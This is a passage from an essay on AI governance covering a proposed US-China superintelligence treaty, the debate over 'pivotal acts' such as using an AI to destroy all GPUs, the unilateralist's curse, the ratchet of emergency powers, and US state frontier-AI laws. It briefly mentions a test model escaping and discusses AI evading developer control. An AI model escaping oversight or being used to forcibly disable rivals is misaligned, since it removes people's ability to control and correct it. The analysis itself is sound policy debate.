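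Carlsmith also worries that democracies might lose a lead to authoritarian governments. He still wants the option of a halt, and like Landemore and Tang he thinks the race may be a stag hunt. His suggested safeguards include dividing oversight among independent bodies, publishing what they do and setting end dates. MIRI's team prefers no end date, because it thinks making superintelligence safe could take decades. As with a national ban, an end date that members could extend seems better, though a state planning to cheat could wait for it to pass.

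### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Supporters of a treaty point out that nuclear inspection has not produced a tyranny. According to MIRI's team, the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities with about 1,400 cameras, and 191 states have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most people never notice the monitoring. This is good evidence that foreign inspectors in sensitive buildings need not threaten ordinary freedom, but weaker evidence for MIRI's particular design.

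| | Nuclear system | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Governing body | 35 states, which vote | The United States and China at first, by consensus |
| What inspectors count | Uranium and plutonium, which most people never use | Chips that run services for a billion people |
| Leaving | Three months' notice, with no general duty to give up reactors | 12 months' notice, and the country gives up its large clusters |
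| Military force | The treaty authorises none | Any member may use it as a last resort |

For decades the IAEA has treated 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, but the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling.

Failure of MIRI's proposed treaty would also be worse than failure of the nuclear system it is modelled on. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons, and the world has survived. In 1991 inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret nuclear programme partly at a site they had been visiting, and governments then agreed on stronger inspections. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, nobody would get a second chance, so its treaty must work better than the nuclear system ever has, which is why MIRI asks for so much more. Critics who think the danger is smaller can accept an inspectorate like the IAEA and reject the rest.

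### Where the talks stand

Governments are far from creating a world government or an enforceable AI treaty. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue with Beijing on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said AI should stay under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks mentioned this.

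The UN voted in 2025 to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, but neither can carry out inspections. On 23 November 2026 Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, had signed a declaration in Paris that promised shared alerts about serious incidents but set no common limits. The United States and China did not sign it. MIRI's team listed a hotline between American and Chinese officials among the first steps towards its treaty, and the incident channel comes close to that. None of these talks has produced a cap on training, a register of chips or any inspectors.

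## Pivotal acts and the charge of vanguardism

Some people in AI safety long expected that governments would never agree on enforceable limits. They discussed an alternative in which the first group to build a powerful AI it could control would use it to end the danger, without asking anyone. Of the ideas that the field's critics attack, this one comes closest to being authoritarian.

Yudkowsky named the pivotal act in 2015 on Arbital, a website he helped found to explain technical subjects. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". He kept the definition narrow because he expected researchers to stretch it until their ordinary work sounded decisive. Curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, does not count, because the danger from superintelligence would remain. *Pivotal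 act* compares the future to a dealer turning over cards until an ace appears, where a red ace is a superintelligence that goes well and a black one is a disaster. Raising the share of red aces from 10 to 90 per cent is pivotal, but raising it from 50 to 51 is not.

Several of Arbital's examples of pivotal acts involve no force. One is making some people much more intelligent than anyone alive. Another is using a limited AI to copy the minds of fifty researchers into computers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, which would give them about 27 years each day to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Arbital also lists preventing every hostile superintelligence from arising, but it counts a world government that monitors dangerous technology as only a borderline case.

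People began to use the term "pivotal act" widely after MIRI published a series of discussions in late 2021. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* complains that most of them picked up the term from context. Some now use it for anything that delays AI by a few years. Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be what You Think they are*, found that many others take it to mean using AI to take over the world. Yudkowsky himself encouraged that reading in *AGI Ruin* (2022), where he describes a pivotal act as one that stops other people from building an AI that destroys the world.

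Yudkowsky's stock example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that train and run AI, using tiny machines designed by an AI to find and destroy them all. He says he does not advocate this. He uses it to show roughly how much power a sufficient act would take, and he thinks a real team should choose something easier to do safely. But he adds that every pivotal act he knows of lies outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that politicians can discuss openly. His disclaimer is therefore less reassuring than he intends, because it leaves outsiders to imagine an unnamed plan that is about as shocking.

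### Why someone might want one

The reasoning in *AGI Ruin* has four premises:

1. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, so one unsafe project anywhere is enough.
2. Chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so a leader who holds back only buys time. Yudkowsky guesses that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too.
3. Persuasion and agreements will not stop all of them.
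4. An AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop them.

If all four are true, the first group with a powerful AI that it can control must use it to stop the rest. For example, if each of the five followers has a 10 per cent chance of building a disastrous system, the chance that at least one does is 41 per cent (1 − 0.9^5). With twenty followers it is 88 per cent.

Readers of these arguments have asked why a leader with a safe AI would need to attack anyone. The leader could develop vaccines, repair insecure software, and threaten to shut down only systems that tried to do harm. It might also extend its lead by selling useful products. This would work if defence can keep up with attack, which seems likelier for hacking than for engineered plagues. One reader who suggested this also admitted its main weakness, that a careful leader may grow more slowly than reckless rivals.

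### How well the word "vanguard" fits

Vanguardism is the belief that a self-appointed group, who think they understand the situation better than everyone else, should act on everyone's behalf without their consent. Lenin made the classic case for it in 1902, arguing that workers left to themselves would only bargain for better wages, and that a party of professional revolutionaries had to lead them.

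A team that carried out a forcible pivotal act would fit most of this definition. Nobody would have chosen the team, which would be able to act because it built the technology first. It would act on a belief about extinction that it had failed to make governments share, since with their consent it would not need to act alone. No court could review the decision beforehand, and nobody could be sure of reversing it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a similar attitude in the field's early days, when its members thought a few very smart people could save the world with "no help, input, or permission required". They kept quiet partly because they feared that publicity would start a race. The article treats the fear as reasonable, since Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped inspire the founding of OpenAI.

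The risks such a team might accept strengthen the charge. Yudkowsky wrote that he would settle for an AI that performed a pivotal task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He believes the alternative is almost certain extinction, and he thought that a team able to do that well could probably get the risk below 5 per cent with slightly more effort. An act with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone would nearly halve the danger if the chance of extinction were otherwise 99 per cent, but would make it five times greater if that chance were otherwise 10 per cent. People who disagreed about the chance of extinction would all bear the risk of the act, but the team would decide whether to take it using only its own estimate.

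The comparison with Lenin is weaker on what happens after the act, because his party meant to govern. Yudkowsky wanted the smallest act that would be enough, partly because an AI with one limited task should be easier to make safe than one that runs the world. Sceptics on LessWrong answered that governments would treat the team as an enemy and rebuild the chip factories. The team would then have to keep destroying factories and hold off every army that tried to stop it, which would in effect make it a world government. A defender suggested machines that would keep destroying chips by themselves, but then nobody could lift the ban. The peaceful examples avoid most of these problems. Copying fifty researchers, for instance, forces nothing on anyone, although somebody would still have to choose the researchers.

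### Critch's objections

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher then at the University of California, Berkeley, made the best-known case against such plans in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He had met at least a dozen people who sincerely believed that an AI company should shut down its rivals by force, using methods such as hacking into their computers, destroying their chips with tiny robots, and making threats. The hacking has sounded less far-fetched since OpenAI's test model escaped.

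Critch accepts that one unsafe project could cause extinction and that there would eventually be one if the world let every project continue. He mainly objects that planning a pivotal act does damage years before anyone could carry it out. A company with such a plan needs staff willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, so other institutions stop trusting it. As it grows, its members begin to suspect new colleagues of disloyalty to the plan. If it ever gets the technology, they will feel pressure to use it quickly. In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that a chief executive would have to wonder whether employees like these might slip out with a copy of the AI and pursue their own idea of the greater good.

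Rivals would hear of a company's plan for a pivotal act from departing staff, and would hurry their own work. Suppose a company needs twelve months to test a new system and is nine months ahead of its nearest rival. It can finish the tests if it expects the rival only to take some of its customers, but it has a strong reason to stop after nine months if it expects the rival to wipe its servers. The company planning the act would also have a strong reason to hide its progress, because a government that learned of it might seize the laboratory.

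Critch objects to AI developers planning to make the world safe from runaway AI on their own. He does not object to the goal, or even to building equipment that could destroy hardware in an emergency. He prefers what he calls a pivotal process, in which many institutions each carry out part of the change. His example is an "AI immune system", with much more secure computers everywhere and a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable machines running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies designed, built and installed the parts in their own territories.

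Yudkowsky answered by asking Critch to describe the "world global dictatorship" that would run the pulse emitters and monitor every computer, and the violence it would inflict on countries that refused. He said that he talks about burning chips so that nobody can mistake how frightening these things are, and that vague proposals sound gentler than they would be. Another reader asked how often the system would be wrong, and whether one based in the United States would fire at a computer in China. These are good questions, and Critch's sketch does not answer them. But the two plans differ in legitimacy even if the equipment is identical, because a parliament can vote to remove emitters it has installed in its own country, and the public has no such vote over a company that has installed them everywhere.

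### "Humanity should do X" is not a plan

Critch thinks the argument for pivotal acts wrongly assumes that the AI company must do everything itself. Long before it has a superintelligence, he argues, it will have surprising abilities to show influential outsiders, who can then help write rules. One reader replied that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," because saying something is the United Nations' job does not help people who cannot get the United Nations to care. The reader agreed with Critch that advocating drastic action is harmful, but thought its supporters were pessimistic about institutions and had not made a logical mistake.

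The pessimists' favourite evidence was research that makes viruses more dangerous. They said governments had not banned it, even though everyone understands the danger of a plague and there is far less money in such research than in AI. That is still broadly true. President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding in May 2025, like the one that ended in 2017, but a pause in one government's funding is well short of a worldwide ban.

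Later events have given Critch's view some support. The abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model pushed a reluctant administration to set up a testing scheme, and members of both parties later introduced bills. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, reports that the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in just over a year and that 112 of them supported its campaign for binding rules. Politicians risk little by supporting a campaign, and the American government's first response to Mythos was erratic. These steps fall far short of stopping every project in the world, which the pessimists say is necessary, but they show that demonstrations and open persuasion can move officials who seemed immovable in 2022.

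Even if governments remain slow, a critic of Critch still has to show that acting alone is more likely to work. Some defenders of acting alone think it is more likely by several orders of magnitude, because a single team needs nobody's agreement. One of Critch's readers described the choice more helpfully as a trade-off between technical ability and political support, in which an unlimited amount of either would make the other unnecessary. Real groups have limited amounts of both. The defenders' estimate depends on the team controlling an AI that can defeat or outwit every government, and most of these defenders also believe that controlling such an AI is extraordinarily hard.

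Scott Alexander, who later wrote parts of Plan A, took an intermediate position in 2022. He agreed that nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but he thought a well-meaning team that found itself able to perform one probably should, since its position would prove that others were close behind and that regulation had failed. He wanted the team to weigh the chance that its own AI was unsafe against the chance that a rival would soon build a worse one. The weakness in this advice is that nearly every team considers itself well-meaning.

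### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why good intentions would not be enough even if every team had them. Suppose that several groups could each take a drastic step alone, that the step would be a mistake, and that each group judges it honestly but imperfectly. The step happens if even one group misjudges it, so the most optimistic group decides for everyone. If each of N groups independently has a chance p of making the error, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With five groups and a 10 per cent chance of error each, that is 41 per cent.

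The same calculation that made five rival AI projects look dangerous also applies to a pivotal act. Advocates of such an act argue that it is dangerous to let many developers each trust their own judgement, but they conclude that the first of those developers should do so.

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", under which groups become less willing to act alone until the bias disappears. They could share what they know or discount their own estimates. A group that is the only one in favour should suspect that it has made the biggest mistake. Groups can also keep their opinions and leave the decision to a law or a vote. In the example of five groups, a majority would make the error less than 1 per cent of the time.

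The curse also affects vetoes. If an act is necessary but needs the agreement of all five groups, a single wrong refusal will block it. When each group has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, the chance that at least one does so is again 41 per cent. This counts against a pivotal process that needs every participant's consent, as it does against treaties that any major power can block. Majority decisions make both errors less likely, but sovereign states seldom agree to be bound by them.

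The 41 per cent figure assumes that the groups' errors are independent. AI companies hire from the same pool of people and read the same research, so five of them might be equivalent to only two or three independent groups, which would lower the figure to between 19 and 27 per cent. The figure also assumes that every group wants the common good. But a company would profit enormously from being the only one left, so its chance of misjudging the act is probably higher than 10 per cent. If only one group could act, the curse would disappear, but the bias from the profit motive would remain.

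Who should vote is an awkward question for AI companies. Bostrom and his co-authors observe that a vote among those able to act leaves out people who never developed the ability because they thought it was a bad idea. A vote among the leading AI companies would leave out every researcher who had refused to work for one, as well as the billions of people the act would affect.

One objection is that people who acted alone have often done great good. Bostrom and his co-authors raise it themselves with the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was false. But these are poor precedents for a pivotal act,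 because Tubman helped people who wanted her help and Petrov chose not to trigger a military response.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat is a closer parallel. In 1939 he realised that uranium might make a bomb, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he told colleagues in Britain, because he feared that Germany would build one first. Bostrom and his co-authors credit him with setting off the British bomb project, though other physicists in Britain soon pressed for a bomb independently. Rotblat meant well but had misjudged Germany's progress. He left the American project in 1944 after learning that the Germans were not close to a bomb, and the project continued without him.

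### Ngo's criticism from inside the field

Most safety advocates have never wanted a pivotal act, but a milder version of the charge may apply to them too. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, favours like-minded people for jobs and grants, recruits students, and tries to keep research and model weights private. Ngo thinks it does this more than most other advocacy groups because its members care about results above all, feel that time is short, and concentrate on recruiting elites.

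Ngo did not say that these strategies are wrong, since nobody achieves much without some power. He argues that outsiders cannot easily tell a sincere motive from a pretext, so they judge a group by how its actions shift the balance of power. This makes a backlash likely, and he counts the accelerationist movement for open-source AI as part of it. He recommends informing the public and creating safeguards against concentrated power, efforts that few people would mistake for a power grab. He also wants competent people in office even if they are not yet worried about AI.

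Ngo later added a warning, which he thought might matter most in practice, against believing that it is your job to "ensure" that things go well. Someone who believes this will try to control other people, because any of them might ruin the plan, and will treat their resistance as a reason to seek more control. The same belief leads to pivotal acts, whose supporters assume that no project in the world can be allowed to fail.

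Some readers found it strange that an employee of OpenAI would make this argument, since the company was trying to build what might be the most powerful technology in history. Ngo had disclosed his job, and he wrote that AI companies also seek power and that the public already expects them to. Other readers doubted that people as varied as university professors and Bay Area activists form one community. A few embraced the charge, saying that the field would fail without its own people in power. One later reviewer accepted Ngo's facts but rated the post worthless as advice, because in American politics any issue that gets enough attention becomes partisan, however politely its advocates behave.

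Ngo has since become harsher. In *What just happened?*, a retrospective on AI alignment research, he argues that no common definition of alignment research now makes it reliably good for the world, and he calls for new norms and ways to hold the field to account. A reply called *Pragmatisation* draws nearly the opposite lesson, that the field has been politically naive and that even a flawed regulator does more than a well-behaved community of bloggers. The two positions are compatible if advocates seek power through legislation. A lobbyist for a licensing law may be pushy and unrepresentative, but legislators can reject the bill. Ngo's criticism applies more strongly when the field gains influence and outsiders have no vote, as when a few donors choose whom to fund or safety researchers decide among themselves which company should lead.

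### Who still defends pivotal acts

The idea's best-known defenders have turned to governments. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in March 2023, Yudkowsky asked states to agree to shut down large training runs. His pessimism helps explain the change, because a pivotal act requires an AI that its makers can control, and MIRI doubts anyone will have one soon. He still favours one of Arbital's peaceful examples, research into raising human intelligence. Alexander's Plan A relies on an agreement between Washington and Beijing. No leading safety organisation now openly recommends that a company disable its rivals by force, though people who privately supported this would have good reasons not to say so.

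Critch wrote in 2022 that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to want pivotal acts, and their public positions still do not include one. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised nearly the reverse, saying that if a careful project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. In 2026 Anthropic called for regulation that would bind Anthropic itself, and OpenAI's leaders proposed limits that all the companies would share.

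The companies share one part of the reasoning. Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. This argument also starts from the belief that someone else will build it, and gives a special responsibility to a group that chose itself. Many safety advocates have acted on it, and according to *Have we already lost?* (2026), their community has largely concentrated its investment in Anthropic. The important difference from a pivotal act is that a company trying to set a good example does not force its rivals to follow.

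Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed something closer to a pivotal act, with governments in charge. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he suggested that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear lead in powerful AI, partly by denying chips to its adversaries. The coalition would use this lead to achieve military superiority, and would offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. Voters in the democracies could remove the leaders who did this, so the plan is not vanguardism towards them. But people in China would have no say, and Critch's warning about fear and haste would apply to their government, which has nuclear weapons.

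## Whether limited powers stay limited

Few safety advocates now want one group to act alone. Most want laws and treaties, which they defend as narrow and accountable. A power is narrow if it applies to few people or firms, aims at a specific harm, and expires on a set date. It is accountable if a legislature created it, officials publish the standards they apply, someone independent can review their decisions, and a later legislature can repeal it.

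A power can be narrow in scope or open to public scrutiny without being both. The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 covered only two models, but nobody outside the government and Anthropic could read it. The ban proposed by Sanders and Casar would need an open vote in Congress, but its list of forbidden traits is very broad.

Critics can accept that a proposal has both qualities when it passes. Their best reply is that powers taken in a crisis tend to outlast it and widen, an effect known as the ratchet.

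### How one power makes the next easier

The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the standard account of the ratchet in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a study of the United States. In a war or a depression, the public demands action, and officials prefer controls to taxes because controls hide the cost. The government shrinks afterwards but stays larger than it would have been without the crisis. Some agencies survive, along with the businesses that profit from them, and judges have by then approved powers they would once have refused. Higgs thought changes in belief mattered most, because people who have lived under a control find it less shocking the next time.

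The Trading with the Enemy Act fits this account well. Congress passed it in 1917 to control dealings with Germany and its allies. In March 1933, more than fourteen years after the fighting ended, President Roosevelt relied on it to close every bank in the country, and Congress approved the closure three days later.

Luke Kemp, who wrote *Democratising Risk* with Carla Zoe Cremer, worries more about rulers. In a 2021 article for the BBC, he used the term "Stomp Reflex" for their habit of abusing emergencies to tighten control. Egypt's government, for example, declared a state of emergency after President Sadat's assassination in 1981, which let the police hold people without charge. The emergency lasted until 2012, the year after a revolution removed Sadat's successor. Kemp's rulers want power for themselves, but Higgs's account is more troubling for safety advocates because it also applies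 to well-meaning officials.

In 2003 the law professor Eugene Volokh examined how one decision can lead to another, even though the same legislature remains free to refuse the second. The first decision may make the next one cheaper or easier. A city that has paid for street cameras can add face recognition for little more, and a government that has compiled a register of AI chips could monitor their use more easily. People also tend to assume that a law's principle is sound because the law exists. Voters pay little attention to small changes, so a series of them can produce a policy that voters would have rejected at the start.

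Politics can also change how officials use a power even when its wording stays the same. The Dossier's *'Safe and Effective'*, a polemic in a partisan newsletter, predicts that once there is an office to license AI, politicians will fight over whose models it approves. The government's treatment of Anthropic makes this prediction hard to dismiss.

### Powers that lasted and powers that lapsed

Emergency law in the United States supports the critics. In 1973 a Senate committee found that four national emergencies were still in force, the oldest declared by Roosevelt in 1933, and that together they gave the president some 470 special powers. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. The Act originally also let Congress end an emergency by a vote the president could not veto.

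In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled, in an immigration case, that Congress can overturn executive decisions only by passing a law, which the president can veto. The president therefore kept the emergency powers, but Congress lost its easiest way of ending them. More than forty emergencies are now in force. President Carter declared the oldest in November 1979 over the American hostages in Iran, and it continues even though they came home in January 1981.

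Congress also passed a law in 1977 to replace the 1917 Act in peacetime. Presidents used it mainly for sanctions until 2025, when President Trump used it to impose tariffs on most imports. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the law did not authorise tariffs, but by then the government had been collecting them for about a year.

The history of surveillance law is more mixed. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 made investigators persuade a special court that each target was a foreign power or its agent. Since 2008, an amendment called Section 702 has let agencies collect foreigners' messages, including those to Americans, from American companies without individual warrants. Congress set the amendment to expire but renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, and the 2024 renewal widened the range of companies that must help. The number of targets rose from about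 89,000 in 2013 to about 290,000 in 2024. But Congress stopped the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015, and in 2020 it let the provision behind that programme expire.

The defenders' best example of a government loosening its controls is encryption. In the early 1990s American companies needed a licence to export strong encryption, because the government classed it as a munition. The version they sold abroad used a weak 40-bit key, and in 1995 a French researcher broke one in eight days. The software industry complained that foreign rivals would take its customers, members of Congress drafted bills to lift the controls, and courts began to treat source code as speech. In January 2000 the government allowed the export of most commercial encryption after a single review. But in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the weak keys that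 programmers had added to comply with the old rules.

Congress has also abolished a licensing agency. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic service and granted none. After economists attacked the board and its own chairman came to favour competition, Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and closed the board at the end of 1984. Libertarians can reply that travellers overpaid for forty years before Congress acted.

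### What the cases can prove about AI

These cases cannot show how often powers grow, because nobody chose them at random. People remember the powers that outlived their purpose and forget most of those that lapsed. A fair test would follow every power that a legislature created in a given year. Government grew a great deal even in Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars, so rising wealth and wider voting rights may explain some of the growth that Higgs attributed to crises.

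The cases are more useful as evidence about what makes a power last. An end date helped when somebody other than the holder of the power had to renew it. A president can renew an emergency alone, but Congress had to vote to keep the phone records provision and did not. If Congress votes on a power every five years, and the power has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each vote, its chance of surviving four votes is 0.8 to the fourth power, or about 41 per cent. If the law has no end date and a 5 per cent chance of repeal in any five years, its chance of surviving twenty years is about 81 per cent.

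It also mattered whether the people subject to the power knew about it and could organise against it. Software companies knew what the encryption export rules cost them, while few targets of Section 702 ever learn that they are targets. By this reasoning, limits on the largest training runs resemble the encryption rules, because rich companies would know what the limits cost and would lobby against them. Powers over scattered individuals, such as the account suspensions in the AI Kill Switch Act or a treaty's monitoring of researchers, are more like Section 702 and more likely to grow.

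The encryption case is little reassurance for safety advocates, because the controls loosened partly under pressure from an industry that wanted them removed. An industry could weaken a limit on AI in the same way, even if the danger were real.

### Three state laws

Defenders can point to existing laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of their duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

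AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the California law, contains the definition of catastrophic risk that the other two states adopted. The term means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that people can easily find elsewhere. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the laws would not cover the use of AI that civil libertarians fear most.

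Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing these risks. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also regularly send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using models inside the company.

The laws differ in their deadlines and fines. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident and fines them up to $1 million per violation. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives them 72 hours and raises the maximum fine to $3 million after the first violation. Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same deadline and fines as New York's law. The Illinois and California laws also protect employees who report dangers, but New York's does not, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

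Illinois adds a yearly audit from 2028. The company hires the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, and the company has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report.

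None of the three laws lets the state block a model. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose facts and leaves buyers to judge them. To penalize a company for breaking its main duties, the state's attorney general must sue, so a judge decides whether it pays. Legislators can repeal any of these laws by an ordinary vote. The laws are therefore fairly narrow and quite accountable, except that none has an end date.

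Safety advocates mainly object that the laws are weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois's audits partly address this, but the fines remain small. A $3 million fine equals about 80 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. Companies also write the frameworks they must follow, so they can reduce their risk of violations by promising less.

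The opposite objection is that the laws reach too far and will reach further. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that they apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, which includes nearly every major developer in the world. It also cites projections that the number of models above the threshold will grow from a handful now to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, without any change to the law. The revenue test should still limit the heavier duties to a few large companies.

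New York and Illinois also forbid large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. No official has to approve the statement, so this isn't a licence, and the statement must list mostly names, addresses and major owners. In Illinois the penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day. But both laws let the agency decide what else the statement must contain, and a future official who wanted a licensing system could start by using that power. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amended New York law also gives the state's financial regulator broad power to make rules.

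The short history of these laws offers evidence for both sides. Bills became narrower on their way to passage. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and an analysis by the California Legislature lists changes to SB 53 that included cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's governor threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless legislators moved it towards California's version. From one state to the next, however, the rules became stricter. Within ten months of SB 53, New York had set a shorter deadline and higher fines than California, and Illinois had required audits. DLA Piper describes a federal proposal under which the government would license the auditors.

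Anthropic supported the state laws, and Amodei explains that they were partly meant to gather evidence for stricter ones. A critic could fairly call this a ratchet that its supporters announced in advance.

Growth alone does not show that a power has been abused. Daniel Didech, an Illinois legislator who spoke at the signing, compared SB 315 to the safeguards that governments built for cars, electricity and air travel, according to the Daily Herald. The car comparison does not support a promise that a power will stay small, because the federal government has added dozens of car safety standards since it began setting them in the late 1960s. But few drivers want to give up seat belts and airbags. A power is more worrying when it grows without a new vote, or when no evidence could ever lead to its reduction.

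Congress may replace the state laws before anyone can see how they develop. OpenAI's proposal would write the state laws' requirements into federal law and then override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The law firm Pillsbury reported in June 2026 that members of both parties had drafted a federal bill that would temporarily suspend some state AI laws. Replacing state laws with a federal law would give companies one set of rules, but a president who wanted to misuse the power to regulate AI would have only one agency to capture.

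### Amodei's limits on the state

Safety advocates usually propose limits on companies. In June 2026 Amodei also proposed limits on governments, because he thinks AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either. Any power to block a model should apply only to the four risks in Anthropic's plan, he wrote, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. His other ideas concern what officials may do with AI:

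- Autonomous weapons should answer to courts and legislatures as well as commanders. A judge or a legal panel might hold an off switch, or developers might train the weapons to respond to legitimate oversight.
- Governments should not use fully autonomous weapons at home.
- Congress should stop agencies from buying Americans' data in bulk and analysing it for surveillance or law enforcement.
- Anyone facing action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI that the government uses in the case.

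The fourth idea is the newest and perhaps the most useful. A small company contesting a fine, or a family contesting a tax bill, could check the government's reasoning with a tool as good as the government's. The idea would be hard to apply to national security cases, where agencies may use classified models. Anthropic would also profit from it, since it sells such tools. The ideas about weapons and surveillance closely match Anthropic's position in its dispute with the Pentagon, but neither fact is a reason to reject them.

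A bigger weakness is that the new power would not depend on these limits. Anthropic published detailed proposals on testing and job losses along with Amodei's essay, but the limits on government are only a list of ideas. Congress could create the power to block models and leave out the limits. Even if it passed both, a court might later strike down a safeguard and leave the power in place, as happened with national emergencies. Legislators can prevent that with a clause that cancels the power if a court strikes down the safeguard. California and Illinois used the more common clause, which keeps the rest of the law in force.

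### The powers compared

The table uses the same four questions to compare the three state laws, the two federal bills of 2026, the federal framework for reviewing models, and the treaty council in MIRI's draft. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives some details of the unpublished framework.

| Power | Who decides | What it covers | How someone can contest it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The company writes its framework, and the attorney general sues over violations | Models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers above $500 million in revenue | Defend the case in court before paying a fine | No end date |
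| New York, RAISE Act | As in California, but a financial regulator also makes rules | As in California | Defend the case in court | No end date |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California, with a yearly auditor whom the company hires | As in California | Defend the case in court, or at a hearing on filing penalties | No end date |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | The homeland security secretary | Systems that took over $100 million of computing to train, from companies earning $500 million from them (the secretary updates both definitions yearly) | Ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, or go to court within 60 days, while the order stands | No end date for the law or for an order |
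| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Congress imposes the ban, and a new department approves advanced systems | Superintelligence, systems with listed traits, and, during the pause, systems at or above 10^25 operations | Defend a prosecution in court (the sponsors' summary mentions no appeal from the department) | The ban is permanent, and the pause ends when the department is staffed and has set rules |
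| Federal framework | Several officials, with no single office in charge | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks | Decline to take part | No end date |
| Treaty council (MIRI's draft) | The United States and China, by consensus | Large training runs, clusters of more than 16 H100 chips, and some research | Propose amendments, which the council may ignore | No end date, and a country that leaves gives up its large clusters |

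The federal framework is the hardest to classify. On paper it is narrow, because it exempts open models and companies can refuse to join. But Axios reports that it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk, so officials could interpret either term broadly. A company that disagreed would have no published standard to cite and no single office to sue, and after June 2026 it could not be sure that refusing was safe. The exemption for open models should please libertarians, but most safety advocates would choose the reverse, because nobody can recall a model's weights after release.

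Under the Kill Switch Act, a bill in the U.S. Congress, the secretary who issues the orders also decides which companies and systems they can reach. In California, a state department only recommends new definitions, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. California's method is safer but slower, which matters because compute thresholds go out of date quickly.

A compromise would let the secretary change the definitions immediately but make each change expire after a year unless Congress enacted it. Giving Congress only the right to object would limit the secretary much less, because the president could veto an objection to a rule made by his own official.

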